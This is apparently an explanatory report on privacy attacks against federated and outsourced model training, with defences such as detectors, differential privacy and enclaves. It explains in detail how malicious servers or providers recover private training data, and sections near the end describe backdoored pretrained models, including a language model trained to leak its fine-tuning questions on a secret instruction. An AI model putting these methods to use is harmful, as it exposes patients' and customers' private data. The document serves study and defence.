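*Hiding in Plain Sight* also introduced SEER, an attack built to pass such checks. The server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder, so the parameters show no hand-made pattern. By Wang and Li's account, SEER can isolate one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512 more than 90% of the time. They argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which makes each record's result depend on the rest of the batch, and that newer networks have largely abandoned this technique. They also expect several local training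 steps to overwrite the server's changes. Both arguments are reasonable, but Wang and Li support them with theory and earlier results and did not run SEER under those conditions. ResNet-18, the network in their detection test, still uses batch normalisation.

Their detector takes five trial training steps on 128 of the participant's records before the real training begins. It records the average, spread and largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target, and raises an alarm if any of these statistics suddenly moves far from its recent values, measured in standard deviations. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

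Wang and Li say the detector covers all known attacks, but they show results for only one, by Wen and colleagues, on one network and one dataset. The biases of the attacked layers jumped by almost 100 billion standard deviations, while an honest model stayed below 4,000 throughout training. That is a clear difference, but the spread of the same layers' weights reached only about 2,200, which is within the honest range. They report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and no test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

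False alarms matter because rounds are large. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest model in a thousand, six or seven phones would drop out of every round of 6,500. This would hardly affect training, but nobody could distinguish a real attack on one phone from the usual false alarms.

### Who would check, and who would risk it

A hospital can inspect the models it receives because it has technical staff, can run its own software, and can test each model on its own patients' data before training. An altered model usually performs badly at its task, so a sudden drop in accuracy halfway through training would be a warning. The first round is harder to judge because an unaltered model is still random and also performs badly.

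Ordinary phone users can't do any of this, because the app trains in the background and only the app could run a detector. A detector in the app would help against an intruder or employee who controls the server but not the app, or against a platform's outside customers. It would not help against a company that controls both, since the company could leave the detector out.

Such a company would still risk exposure if outsiders examined the models it sent. These experiments don't measure how well that risk deters attacks, but the effect probably depends on how many people the company attacks. Suppose one phone in 10,000 belongs to a researcher who saves and studies every model. An attack on a million phones would reach about 100 of these researchers, while an attack on 100 selected phones would have only about a 1% chance of reaching any. The risk of being caught is therefore a fair reason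 to doubt that a company would collect data from everyone this way, but it gives little assurance to a journalist or politician who has been singled out.

Participants can also protect themselves by adding noise to their updates, but at ε = 10, Gong and colleagues still recovered images with a typical error of about 10% of the brightness range. On a phone, the company's app would again have to add the noise. Users who don't trust the company need outside evidence of what its software does, such as hardware that can verify what code the server is running.

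## From 2022: joint training of language models

A hospital that wants a language model for its own notes usually takes a model that someone else has trained on public text and trains it a little further, which is known as fine-tuning. Several hospitals can fine-tune a model jointly with the protocols described so far, but the updates are much larger. Google's jointly trained keyboard models have up to 10 million parameters, while a small modern language model has about 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, one full update to a model of that size takes 14 gigabytes.

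### Small added matrices

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this traffic. It freezes the original model and trains small additions to it. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W + AB

where only A and B change during training. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. A has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. At r = 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of W. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, give 1 to 64 as the usual range for r.

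With LoRA, averaging A and B separately can give the wrong update, because the change to the model is their product. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one participant finishes with A = 1 and B = 3 while another finishes with A = 3 and B = 1. Both have changed the model by 3, but the server's averages are 2 and 2, which give a change of 4. Noise causes a similar problem, because noise in A multiplies noise in B. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning under differential privacy often loses a lot of accuracy.

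### Recovering words in the right order

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A copied photograph with slightly wrong pixels still shows the same face, but one wrong token can change a name or a dose. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows a note about a newborn that its attack recovered almost completely. A reader could easily correct "sep and is" to "sepsis", but would have no reason to doubt "Oliver", which was "Olivero" in the original. Word order matters too, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

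Researchers therefore use several scores, each with a maximum of 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the copy shares with the original, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both.

Gradient matching, introduced in 2019, searches for data that fit an update. It works poorly on text because there is no word halfway between "dog" and "cat". *LAMP* (2022) alternated this search with reordering the words, using the language model GPT-2 to score how natural each order was. Against BERT, an older language model, it scored 90 on ROUGE-1 (matching words) and 52 on ROUGE-2 (matching word pairs) for a single short sentence. For a batch of eight sentences, the scores were 53 and 13.

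A fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, who can test every word in it. *DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that does this, which an honest-but-curious server can use to recover whole batches of text exactly.

The first attention layer multiplies each token's embedding, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix. Each column of that matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose an embedding has three numbers and the batch contains only "knee", (1, 0, 1), and "pain", (0, 1, 1). The server might receive the columns (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 4). In both, the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in any weighted sum of these embeddings. The server checks the embedding of every token in the vocabulary against this rule. "Knee" and "pain" pass, while "gone", at (1, 1, 0), fails.

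If the batch also contained "gone", mixtures of the three embeddings could produce any three numbers, so every word would pass the test. The test therefore works only when the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. An embedding has 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

To find the order of the tokens, the server repeats the test on the second attention layer. GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right, so this layer's input at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. The server can therefore build a sentence one token at a time, keeping only the continuations that pass. BERT uses the whole sentence at every position, so the server has to test complete sentences, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

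The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's score falls sharply once the batch contains too many tokens. BERT's score was already down to 37 with a batch of eight. Larger models have longer embeddings, so they can expose more text.

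Local training steps, which defeated most of the image searches, hardly interfere with this attack. When a participant made ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four, the server still scored 95, though the score fell to 84 when the learning rate was five times higher. Every step adds mixtures of the same first-layer embeddings, so the same test works on the total update.

### Longer documents and noisy gradients

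Eight passages of 512 tokens reach Llama 2 7B's limit of 4,096, so a hospital that trains on long notes could easily exceed it. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack designed for such batches. The attack shortlists likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences with help from a language model, and calculates each candidate's gradient. It then picks the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. On batches of 16 long film reviews and a model with 6 billion parameters, it scored 76 on ROUGE-L, compared with 32 for DAGER.

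Part of that gap may come from how Li and Li reran DAGER. Their version scored 85 on batches of 16 short sentences, while the original paper reports perfect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores on two other models. A score of 76 is far from exact recovery, but it could still expose a lot of a patient's history.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) made the attack less sensitive to noise. The researchers measure how far a guess is from passing the test and adjust it gradually, so a small error no longer rules out the right word. With noise of 0.001 added to the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model, their attack still scored above 70 on ROUGE-1, while DAGER recovered almost nothing. They call this the first successful reconstruction against differential privacy in joint training, although the size of the noise alone does not determine ε.

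Meerza and colleagues report a test under "DP" with ε = 0.3. Their ε is the clipping limit, not the privacy budget, for which 0.3 would be a strong guarantee. The noise in their test is 30,000 times smaller than the clipping limit, whereas in Google's keyboard training it is seven times larger. The attack's success in recovering text here is therefore not evidence against differential privacy at a useful budget. The researchers avoided adding more noise because it reduced the model's accuracy too much, which is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on this defence.

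### Does it help to share only LoRA updates?

Sharing fewer gradients helps, but not enough to keep the text private. Meerza and colleagues attacked batches of four short sentences when participants shared full gradients, used a form of LoRA, or used adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the frozen model. Each table cell gives the ROUGE-1 score, then the ROUGE-2 score.

| Model | Full gradient | LoRA | Adapters |
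|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 / 91.2 | 61.9 / 40.3 | 45.7 / 33.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |

With LoRA, the attacker recovers over half of the words but loses most of the word order. The gradient of A has only r columns, so the DAGER test works only when the batch has fewer than r tokens, and at r = 16 a single ordinary sentence can exceed that limit. *DAGER* reports a score of about 95 against LoRA, but this was with r = 256 and four short reviews.

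As with images, the number of shared parameters does not reliably indicate how safe the data is. The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored above 99 on batches of up to 128 when participants trained adapters. It starts from an adapter placed directly after the embeddings, where the server can again test the vocabulary word by word, and it does not directly apply to LoRA. Sami and colleagues got round LoRA's rank limit, but their malicious server first had to supply a corrupted pretrained model.

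A participant could instead withhold the gradients that these attacks depend on. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes freezing the attention layers for privacy and argues that this reduces quality only slightly, because a pretrained model's attention already works well on new tasks.

LoRA also affects what the finished model reveals to its users. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA greatly reduced memorisation with little or no loss of performance, in tests with three participants and models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also found less leakage with LoRA, but attributed it to smaller capacity and slower learning. Leakage from a model with 8 billion parameters rose later in training, so some of LoRA's protection may only be a delay.

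### FlexOlmo: one module from each data holder

In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, each data holder trains one module by itself and hands over the finished module instead of sending rounds of updates.

The design is a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model has a feedforward network in each layer that processes tokens one by one. A mixture of experts has several such networks in each layer, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The modules come together like this:

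1. Every data holder downloads the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. It copies the model's feedforward networks. It trains the copies on its own text, with the originals running alongside them and everything from the public model frozen.
3. It also trains a list of numbers for the router, which starts as an average of embeddings of its own documents. The better this list matches a token, the more likely the router is to choose the module.
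4. The developer puts all the modules and their router lists side by side in one model. This requires no training on the combined data.

The modules can work together because each learned to work with the same frozen model. In a test with four datasets, one of them public, leaving out this shared training setup lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8. The public model alone scored 36.9.

The final model has eight modules, one public and seven trained on text that stands in for private data. The table compares it with three alternatives: the public model, a model trained further only on mathematics, and BTM, the best earlier way of combining separately trained models.

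| Model | Average | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| BTM | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 |

Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but these averages give 24%, and the averages from the smaller test give 30%. Their reported 10% gain over BTM does match the table. Much of the improvement comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model was very weak.

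Keeping the data apart moderately lowered performance. In the smaller test, a mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo, but used twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

The seven sets included news, program code, academic papers and Reddit posts, mostly from public sources, and each module trained on 50 billion tokens. Few hospitals have that much text, but the computing is more manageable. The public model was trained on a trillion tokens in three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, eight such processors would take about ten days to train on 50 billion tokens, or somewhat longer because two sets of feedforward networks run at once.

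A data holder can later withdraw its module. No other module has learned from the data holder's text, so deleting the module removes what the model learned from it. In an experiment, deleting the news module made the model worse at writing news and barely changed its performance on other tasks. Withdrawal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

### How much text a module gives away

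To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 of the mathematics documents and prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each. They generated ten continuations of 256 tokens per document, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model, which had not been trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1% of them, presumably because some continuations are predictable. The model trained further on mathematics reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics module reproduced 0.7%.

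The 1.6% figure is probably the better guide for a data holder, because whoever receives a module can run it on its own. Shi and colleagues expect their other sets to leak less, since the mathematics set was the smallest and its module trained on it three times. But the test counts only long passages, so a model that correctly completed a patient's name and diagnosis and then went wrong would not count as leaking. Even 0.7% of a million patient notes would be 7,000 notes. The researchers recommend that holders of sensitive text train their modules with differential privacy, which each can do without involving the others.

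### Training from scratch at distant sites

Developers also split training across sites for reasons other than privacy. Ordinary large-scale training exchanges gradients after every step, which requires very fast connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, adapted federated averaging to train language models on groups of processors with poor connections between them. Each site takes many local steps per round. The system then averages the sites' changes and applies the result with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' direction. With eight sites training on a public collection of web pages, this worked as well as synchronising after every step and used 500 times less communication.

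Follow-up work such as *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) has the same purpose. One company can own all the sites and all the text in a training run of this kind, so the run is not evidence that the method protects data.

Projects that do aim to keep data private seem mostly to fine-tune existing models. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), institutions jointly fine-tune a model with LoRA and similar methods on a platform from the company Sherpa.ai. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) mentions joint training across US nuclear security laboratories and fine-tuning across four supercomputers. Shi and colleagues say joint training of language models remains uncommon because synchronisation takes substantial resources and performance suffers.

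Synchronising less often makes some attacks harder. A site that takes 500 steps with 100,000 tokens each has processed 50 million tokens, far too many for the DAGER test. But the server also receives the site's complete model at the end of each round. It can prompt the model with the beginning of a document and check whether it continues with private text, as Shi and colleagues did.

### What a contributor reveals

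| Design | What others can examine | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without masks | Every update | The server |
| Joint training with secure aggregation | The sum of each round's updates and each shared model | The server and the participants |
| FlexOlmo | One finished module and its router list | Anyone who receives the module |
| Joint training inside an enclave that releases nothing earlier | The final model | The model's users |

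Participants can also attack one another when they jointly train a language model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026) describes how one participant can recover the others' text.

FlexOlmo's router list may also reveal something about the dataset as a whole, because it starts as an average over the holder's documents. A company that wants to hide what subjects it works on would need to protect this list as well as the text.

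Secure aggregation cannot hide a FlexOlmo module, because the developer never adds the modules together. A data holder can withdraw from FlexOlmo only because its contribution stays separate, but this separation also lets others study the contribution in isolation.

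## From 2017: why these schemes do not carry over to a single untrusted provider

A data holder may have no partners to train with. For example, a clinic with 50,000 X-rays may lack machine-learning staff and suitable computers, so it hires one company to do the work. Joint training gives such a customer little protection, because the method's safeguards depend on other participants or on training code the customer has reason to trust.

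*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes how these services worked at the time. Google gave customers of its Prediction API no information about the type of model or the training. Amazon let them choose a few settings, such as the size of the model, and Microsoft let them pick a type of model but hid the details of the algorithm. Many providers also kept the finished model and charged for each query. Hunt and colleagues assume that providers have no real wish to steal data and would give up access to it to win more customers. This is plausible for the company as a whole, but it does not cover a dishonest employee or an intruder.

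### Four arrangements

What a provider can learn depends on who writes the training code and whose machines run it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the training code | Whose machines run it | What the provider can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading the records | The provider | The provider's | The records |
| Running the provider's code at home | The provider | The customer's | The finished model or its answers, if the customer releases them |
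| Renting the provider's machines | The customer | The provider's | Anything in the machines' memory, including the records |
| Fine-tuning the provider's pretrained model | The customer | The customer's | The fine-tuned model or its answers, if the customer releases them |

A customer who uploads records has only the provider's promise not to misuse them. Running the provider's code on the customer's own machines keeps the records in-house, which seems much safer, but the finished model is often shared outside. Algorithm marketplaces create a similar situation. On Algorithmia, a customer could pay to use a developer's secret training program, which the marketplace ran without internet access. The developer never saw the data but might later use the model.

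### What each protection needs

**Local training** requires each participant to have enough computing power. The clinic may not have the machines, and phones have the same problem with large networks. Mao, Hong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Computation Offloading for Parallel Deep Neural Networks Training* that joint training takes intensive computing and a fast, stable connection, which many portable devices lack.

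**Secure aggregation** hides each participant's update in a total, so it needs updates from other participants. If the clinic divided its X-rays among three departments and each masked its update, the masks would hide each department's contribution, but the provider would still learn the total, which is the clinic's update.

**Participant-level noise** keeps the probability of producing any given model close to what it would be without one participant's data. With only one participant, this means close to the probability when training on no data at all. Suppose that training on no records would produce a model with 90% accuracy once in a million attempts. At ε = 1, training on the clinic's X-rays could produce such a model at most 2.7 times in a million, and at ε = 10 at most about 2% of the time. To succeed in half of all attempts, the clinic would need an ε of at least 13. It could start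 from a public model that already reaches 90%, but the guarantee would still prevent its own X-rays from improving that model much.

**Record-level noise** still works, because it hides one X-ray among 50,000 no matter how many parties own them. But if the provider clips the gradients and adds the noise on its own machines, it sees the X-rays. If the clinic runs the provider's program on the clinic's machines instead, the program could leave out the noise. It could also add the noise correctly, then break the privacy guarantee by going back to the original data and writing a few X-rays into the finished model.

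*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by dividing the work between two programs. A secret program computes gradients from the records. An open program, which the data holders can inspect, limits the size of the gradients, adds noise and blocks every other way for data to leave the secret program. The privacy guarantee then holds even if the secret program is malicious. Both programs must run where neither side can tamper with them, so the design uses protected hardware.

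### Who chose the code

Most of these protections assume that data holders know what the training program does. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) reviews earlier systems, including the 2015 scheme for sharing a fraction of the parameters, and notes that the training algorithm in all of them is "public and agreed upon". A malicious algorithm would be a threat only if someone tricked the users into running it.

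In *Chiron*, Hunt and colleagues make the same distinction. The model's structure and training algorithm are public in collaborative learning, but the provider keeps them secret in outsourced learning. Shokri and Shmatikov, who invented the 2015 scheme, co-wrote *Chiron*, so this is also their view of when joint training stops being suitable.

In 2015 they had relied on that openness to rule out secret uses of a participant's data. A customer running a secret program has no such assurance, even on the customer's own computer.

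So the number of participants is only part of the difference. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that a malicious server can also reconstruct participants' data in joint training if it can alter the training code they run. According to the paper, developers often install trusted libraries without reviewing them thoroughly, and even widely used machine-learning projects often rely on basic tests, such as checking that the output has the right shape.

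### Hiding records in a model

Song and colleagues tested how much a malicious training program could leak through the model alone. Their program has no network connection, the provider cannot watch it run, and the customer erases everything except the model afterwards. The customer also tests the model on records held back from training, and checks that it does not do much better on the training records. The customer releases the model only after these checks, either in full or as a service that answers queries.

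#### In the parameters

The simplest method stores data in digits that the model does not need. A network works about as well with a parameter of 0.731 as with 0.731846, so the program can change the last three digits to 295 to store three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

Song and colleagues did the same with binary digits, after compressing and encrypting the data. Their network for the CIFAR-10 photographs had 460,000 parameters of 32 bits each. They overwrote the last 18 bits of each parameter, which stored about a megabyte of training data and lowered accuracy from 92.89% to 92.75%. A model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic held 70% of its roughly 11,000 training documents, with almost no change in accuracy.

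Two other methods hide data during ordinary training by adding a term to the loss. One term favours parameters that rise and fall with the pixel values of chosen photographs. The other favours parameters whose signs encode a message, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. A customer could mistake either for regularisation, a standard extra term that discourages overly complex models. The sign method uses eight parameters per pixel. It stored 56 greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs with an average error of 3.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and reduced accuracy by 0.58 percentage points.

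#### In the answers

If the provider can only query the model and cannot read its parameters, the malicious program adds meaningless pictures to the training data and hides the message in their labels.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 181. The program divides the brightness scale into 16 equal bands, numbered from 0, and the pixel falls in band 11. In binary that is 1011, which splits into 10 and 11, or 2 and 3. If class 2 is "bird" and class 3 is "cat", the program generates two pictures, each black except for one pixel, and labels the first "bird" and the second "cat". The provider knows how the program generated these pictures, so it can make them again and run the released model on them. If the model classifies them as "bird" and "cat", the provider knows that the original pixel was in band 11.

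With 49,000 meaningless pictures added to the 50,000 real ones, the CIFAR-10 network encoded 25 training photographs, and its accuracy fell by 0.69 percentage points. The recovered pixel values were off by an average of 7.6 out of 255. With 98,000 meaningless pictures, the network encoded 50 photographs, and its accuracy fell by 1.41 points. The method worked even on a model that could output only "male" or "female". Seventeen complete faces were recovered from that model, and its accuracy fell by half a point.

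Twenty-five photographs are only one in every 2,000, so this would be a poor way to steal a whole collection. But the program can read all the records and select which ones to hide, so it is a serious threat to particular patients.

The loss of accuracy also varies more than the paper's summary suggests. A network that recognised the faces of 530 people lost 2.6 points when it encoded 22 photographs and 3.7 points when it encoded 44, although Song and colleagues call the malicious models' accuracy "virtually identical" to that of normal models in all cases.

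### Why the model passes its tests

An accuracy test measures only how well the model classifies ordinary photographs, so it can't reveal that the model has memorised labels for black pictures with one bright pixel.

The two tasks hardly interfere because large networks have much more capacity than their main task needs. When Song and colleagues trained face classifiers of different sizes, the larger ones were about as accurate as the smaller ones at their main task but much better at memorising the meaningless pictures. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what else a model has stored. Shmatikov and Song wrote in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* that there was no way to measure what a model had learned from its training data.

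The researchers could recognize the 0.69-point drop as a warning because they had also trained an honest model, which reached 92.89% accuracy. The clinic would see only a model with about 92.2% accuracy and would not know that 92.89% was possible. If it could train a good model of its own for comparison, it would have little need for the provider.

#### Countermeasures

Song and colleagues suggest replacing the low bits of every parameter with random bits. This destroys anything hidden there without affecting the model's performance, but it does not stop the attack that uses meaningless pictures.

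A customer could also look at the distribution of the parameters. In a normal network they form a bell curve around zero, while the method that ties parameters to pixel values produces a very different shape. But the customer has to know what distribution to expect for that network, and training on meaningless pictures leaves the distribution looking normal.

Reading the code may not help much either, because adding extra pictures to the training data is a common practice called data augmentation, and the malicious loss terms resemble ordinary ones. Song and colleagues wanted training software to ensure that a model captures only what its task requires, but they left open how to define or enforce this. Shmatikov and Song expected differential privacy to play a role, but they did not know whether any private training method could stop a model from learning unintended facts while keeping it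 accurate.

The more reliable remedy is to keep the provider away from the finished model. If only the clinic can query it, the provider cannot extract the hidden X-rays from the model's answers. Hunt and colleagues rely on this restriction in their design. The restriction rules out publishing the model or offering it to the public, which is often the reason for training it.

### Newer hiding places

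Companies often compress a model before using it, by rounding its parameters or removing the small ones. This destroys data hidden by the low-bit method, even if nobody suspects it is there. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called GradLock that survives compression. The malicious code writes training images into selected parameters before training begins, then blocks changes to them. The rest of the network learns to work around them. Anyone who knows which parameters to read can extract nearly exact copies of the images in less than a second.

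The researchers hid this code in a convenient utility module, and 93.3% of participants in a user study failed to notice it. One setting the researchers consider is the secure research environment, where analysts may take out a trained model but not records. GradLock assumes that users neither train with differential privacy nor monitor the gradients. A user who compared the parameters before and after training might notice that some had not changed.

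In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) hide far more data in a model offered as a query service. They train an image classifier to respond to special index patterns, each standing for one small patch of one training image. When the attacker sends a pattern, the model outputs that patch's pixels instead of a classification. By sending every pattern in the index, the attacker can reassemble complete images and know that they are genuine.

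This attack stored 5,000 images, compared with 25 or 50 in the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by about 9% on two benchmarks, which a customer is much more likely to notice. A model that outlined regions in brain scans memorised its entire training set and lost 4.2% of its performance, which would be easier to miss. Luzon and colleagues also propose a filter that recognises the index patterns by measuring how much information a query image contains, but they warn that attackers could make the patterns less obvious.

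### Pretrained models that capture fine-tuning data

A customer who writes all the training code can still have private data exposed if they start from a provider's pretrained model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how a provider can alter the model so that fine-tuning writes some of the customer's records into its parameters.

The attack uses the same division as gradient inversion. A server in joint training can divide the gradients as soon as it receives them, but here the provider sees only the finished model, after thousands of steps. A captured record therefore has to remain intact through the rest of the training. Feng and Tramèr use neurons that switch off after capturing one record to solve this.

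Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1.5. A record of three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), gives 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the neuron responds. Training changes each weight by the matching pixel times some number, and the bias by that number. If the number is −2, the weights become (0.6, −0.8, 0) and the bias becomes −3.5. No record with pixel values between 0 and 1 can now make the result positive, so ReLU keeps the neuron's output at zero and its parameters stop changing.

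The provider knows the original parameters, so it subtracts them from the final ones and gets (−0.4, −1.8, −1.0) for the weights and −2 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), which is the customer's record.

The neuron switches off only if the bias change is negative and large enough. The altered model makes the change large enough by amplifying the neuron's signal until the model's prediction for that record is practically random. A wrong prediction makes the change negative, but a correct one makes it positive, so the neuron keeps responding and the captured record gets mixed with others. A correct prediction occurs about one time in ten with 10 classes and about one time in a thousand with 1,000 classes.

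On a simple network with 64 of these neurons, most of the recovered photographs were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered dozens of records from larger image and text models. These models were harder to alter without damage; the changes lowered their accuracy, and the reported results come from runs in which fine-tuning did not break down. A provider could partly make up for the lost accuracy by starting from a more capable model.

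#### Less room for a large privacy budget

If the clinic adds the noise itself with code it trusts, record-level differential privacy holds even when the pretrained model is malicious. But an altered model can bring the actual leakage close to the proven limit. Feng and Tramèr set the parameters so that only one target record activated a particular neuron very strongly. After clipping, almost all of that record's influence fell on the few parameters connected to the neuron, which is the worst case the privacy proof allows for. An attacker who only queried the finished model could then detect the record almost as well as the proof permits.

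The argument developers often give for accepting a large ε, that real attackers learn much less than the bound allows, fails if the provider of the pretrained model is untrusted. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker who is 50% confident that a record was used in training to become 99.97% confident.

Other altered models make existing attacks stronger. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes changing a model so that its loss on chosen records is abnormal, which makes it easier to tell later whether a customer fine-tuned on them. The attacker only needs to query the customer's service. The paper also notes that safer file formats for models do not solve this problem, because the harmful part is in the parameters and nobody can tell what they will do by inspecting them. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes PreCurious,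 an attack that prepares a model to overfit quickly on private data and to finish training late, so that it memorises more.

#### Asking a language model for its training data

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the provider of a language model can recover fine-tuning data through an ordinary chat service. Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers and offers it to the public. When the provider gives the instruction, the model repeats the company's questions.

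The instruction also specifies the first word of the question, which the provider can guess because most questions begin with one of a few words. The 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the questions in one test dataset and 96.4% in the other.

In the best case, the provider recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, or 94.9% if it knew every opening word in advance. Results varied between models. From a model with 7 billion parameters, the provider recovered 39.6% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 9.1% from the same model without the special training. The special training did not noticeably reduce the models' scores on general tests.

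A company might test a model for leaks by asking, in its own words, for the training questions. This worked when the secret instruction was in plain English, because a reworded version still recovered 26.7% of the questions. When the instruction was a nonsense phrase, it recovered 35.9% of the questions, but asking in plain English recovered only 6.2%, about the normal rate. Fine-tuning for longer could make the leak worse, and differential privacy reduced the leak but also greatly reduced quality.

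By default, several fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, and the attack relies on this. Training on the answers alone should weaken the attack considerably, because the model would not be trained directly to reproduce the questions.

#### The same weakness in joint training

Hospitals that fine-tune a model together usually download it from the server, so they face this threat too. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a malicious server that supplies a corrupted adapter. Each neuron in the adapter captures at most one training text, and the next layer cancels the adapter's effect on the model's output. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning texts, although the server received only the sum of the participants' updates. It works best if the server has public texts similar to the private ones.

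With the corrupted pretrained model from Sami and colleagues, the server overcomes the limit of LoRA's small rank by recovering different tokens from different blocks of the network. Each block exposes at most as many tokens as the rank, but every block except the last can contribute. With a rank of 16 and 12 blocks, the server could recover up to 176 tokens.

### What does carry over

The clinic can restore the missing assumption by requiring public training code. If it runs a widely examined program on its own machines, the provider has no secret code in which to hide the 2017 attacks. Record-level noise then works as intended, and a small ε limits how much even a corrupted pretrained model can capture from any one record. The clinic might need to hire another company to check the program, and the provider would have to reveal its methods.

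Secret sharing also carries over, because it depends on how many parties hold the shares and not on how many own the data. One customer can divide its data among several providers. Suppose a patient's severity score is 2, and the clinic gives 7 to one company and −5 to another. To multiply the score by 3, each company multiplies its own share and gets 21 or −15. The results add up to 6, the correct answer, and neither company has seen the score. (Real shares wrap around, like the masks in secure aggregation.)

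Training also requires multiplying hidden numbers by each other, which takes extra messages between the companies and makes the method slow for large networks. The clinic must also find companies that will not combine their shares, so it cannot use a single provider. Even then, the clinic must trust the training program, because a malicious one could process the shares correctly and still hide X-rays in the finished model.

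In the design by Mao and colleagues, a customer with weak computers runs only the first layer of the network on its own machines, adds noise to the layer's output and sends the result to a rented server, which trains the remaining layers. They found that keeping only the first layer with the customer gave the best balance between computing, privacy and accuracy.

The server never receives the original pictures, but the design assumes the server is honest-but-curious. The server also calculates the loss, so it needs the correct labels. For the clinic's X-rays, those labels could be the patients' diagnoses.

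## From 2018: training on a provider's machines without showing it the data

The clinic with 50,000 X-rays could safely use a provider's computers if they had a part that the provider could not read, which is what an enclave is meant to be. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access by all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs a cloud company's virtual machines).

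Before sending anything, the clinic has to know that it is dealing with a real enclave and which program is inside. It finds out through attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it. Changing a single line of code gives a different fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. The clinic checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
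4. If they match, the clinic and the enclave agree on an encryption key, and the clinic uses it to send the X-rays.

The clinic now has to trust the processor's manufacturer, but no longer the company that runs the machine. This helps only if the clinic knows what the program does. If the provider keeps the code secret, the clinic has the fingerprint of a program it has never seen. That program could train a model as promised and also send the X-rays to the provider, and the attestation would still be correct.

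### Chiron: a sandbox inside the enclave

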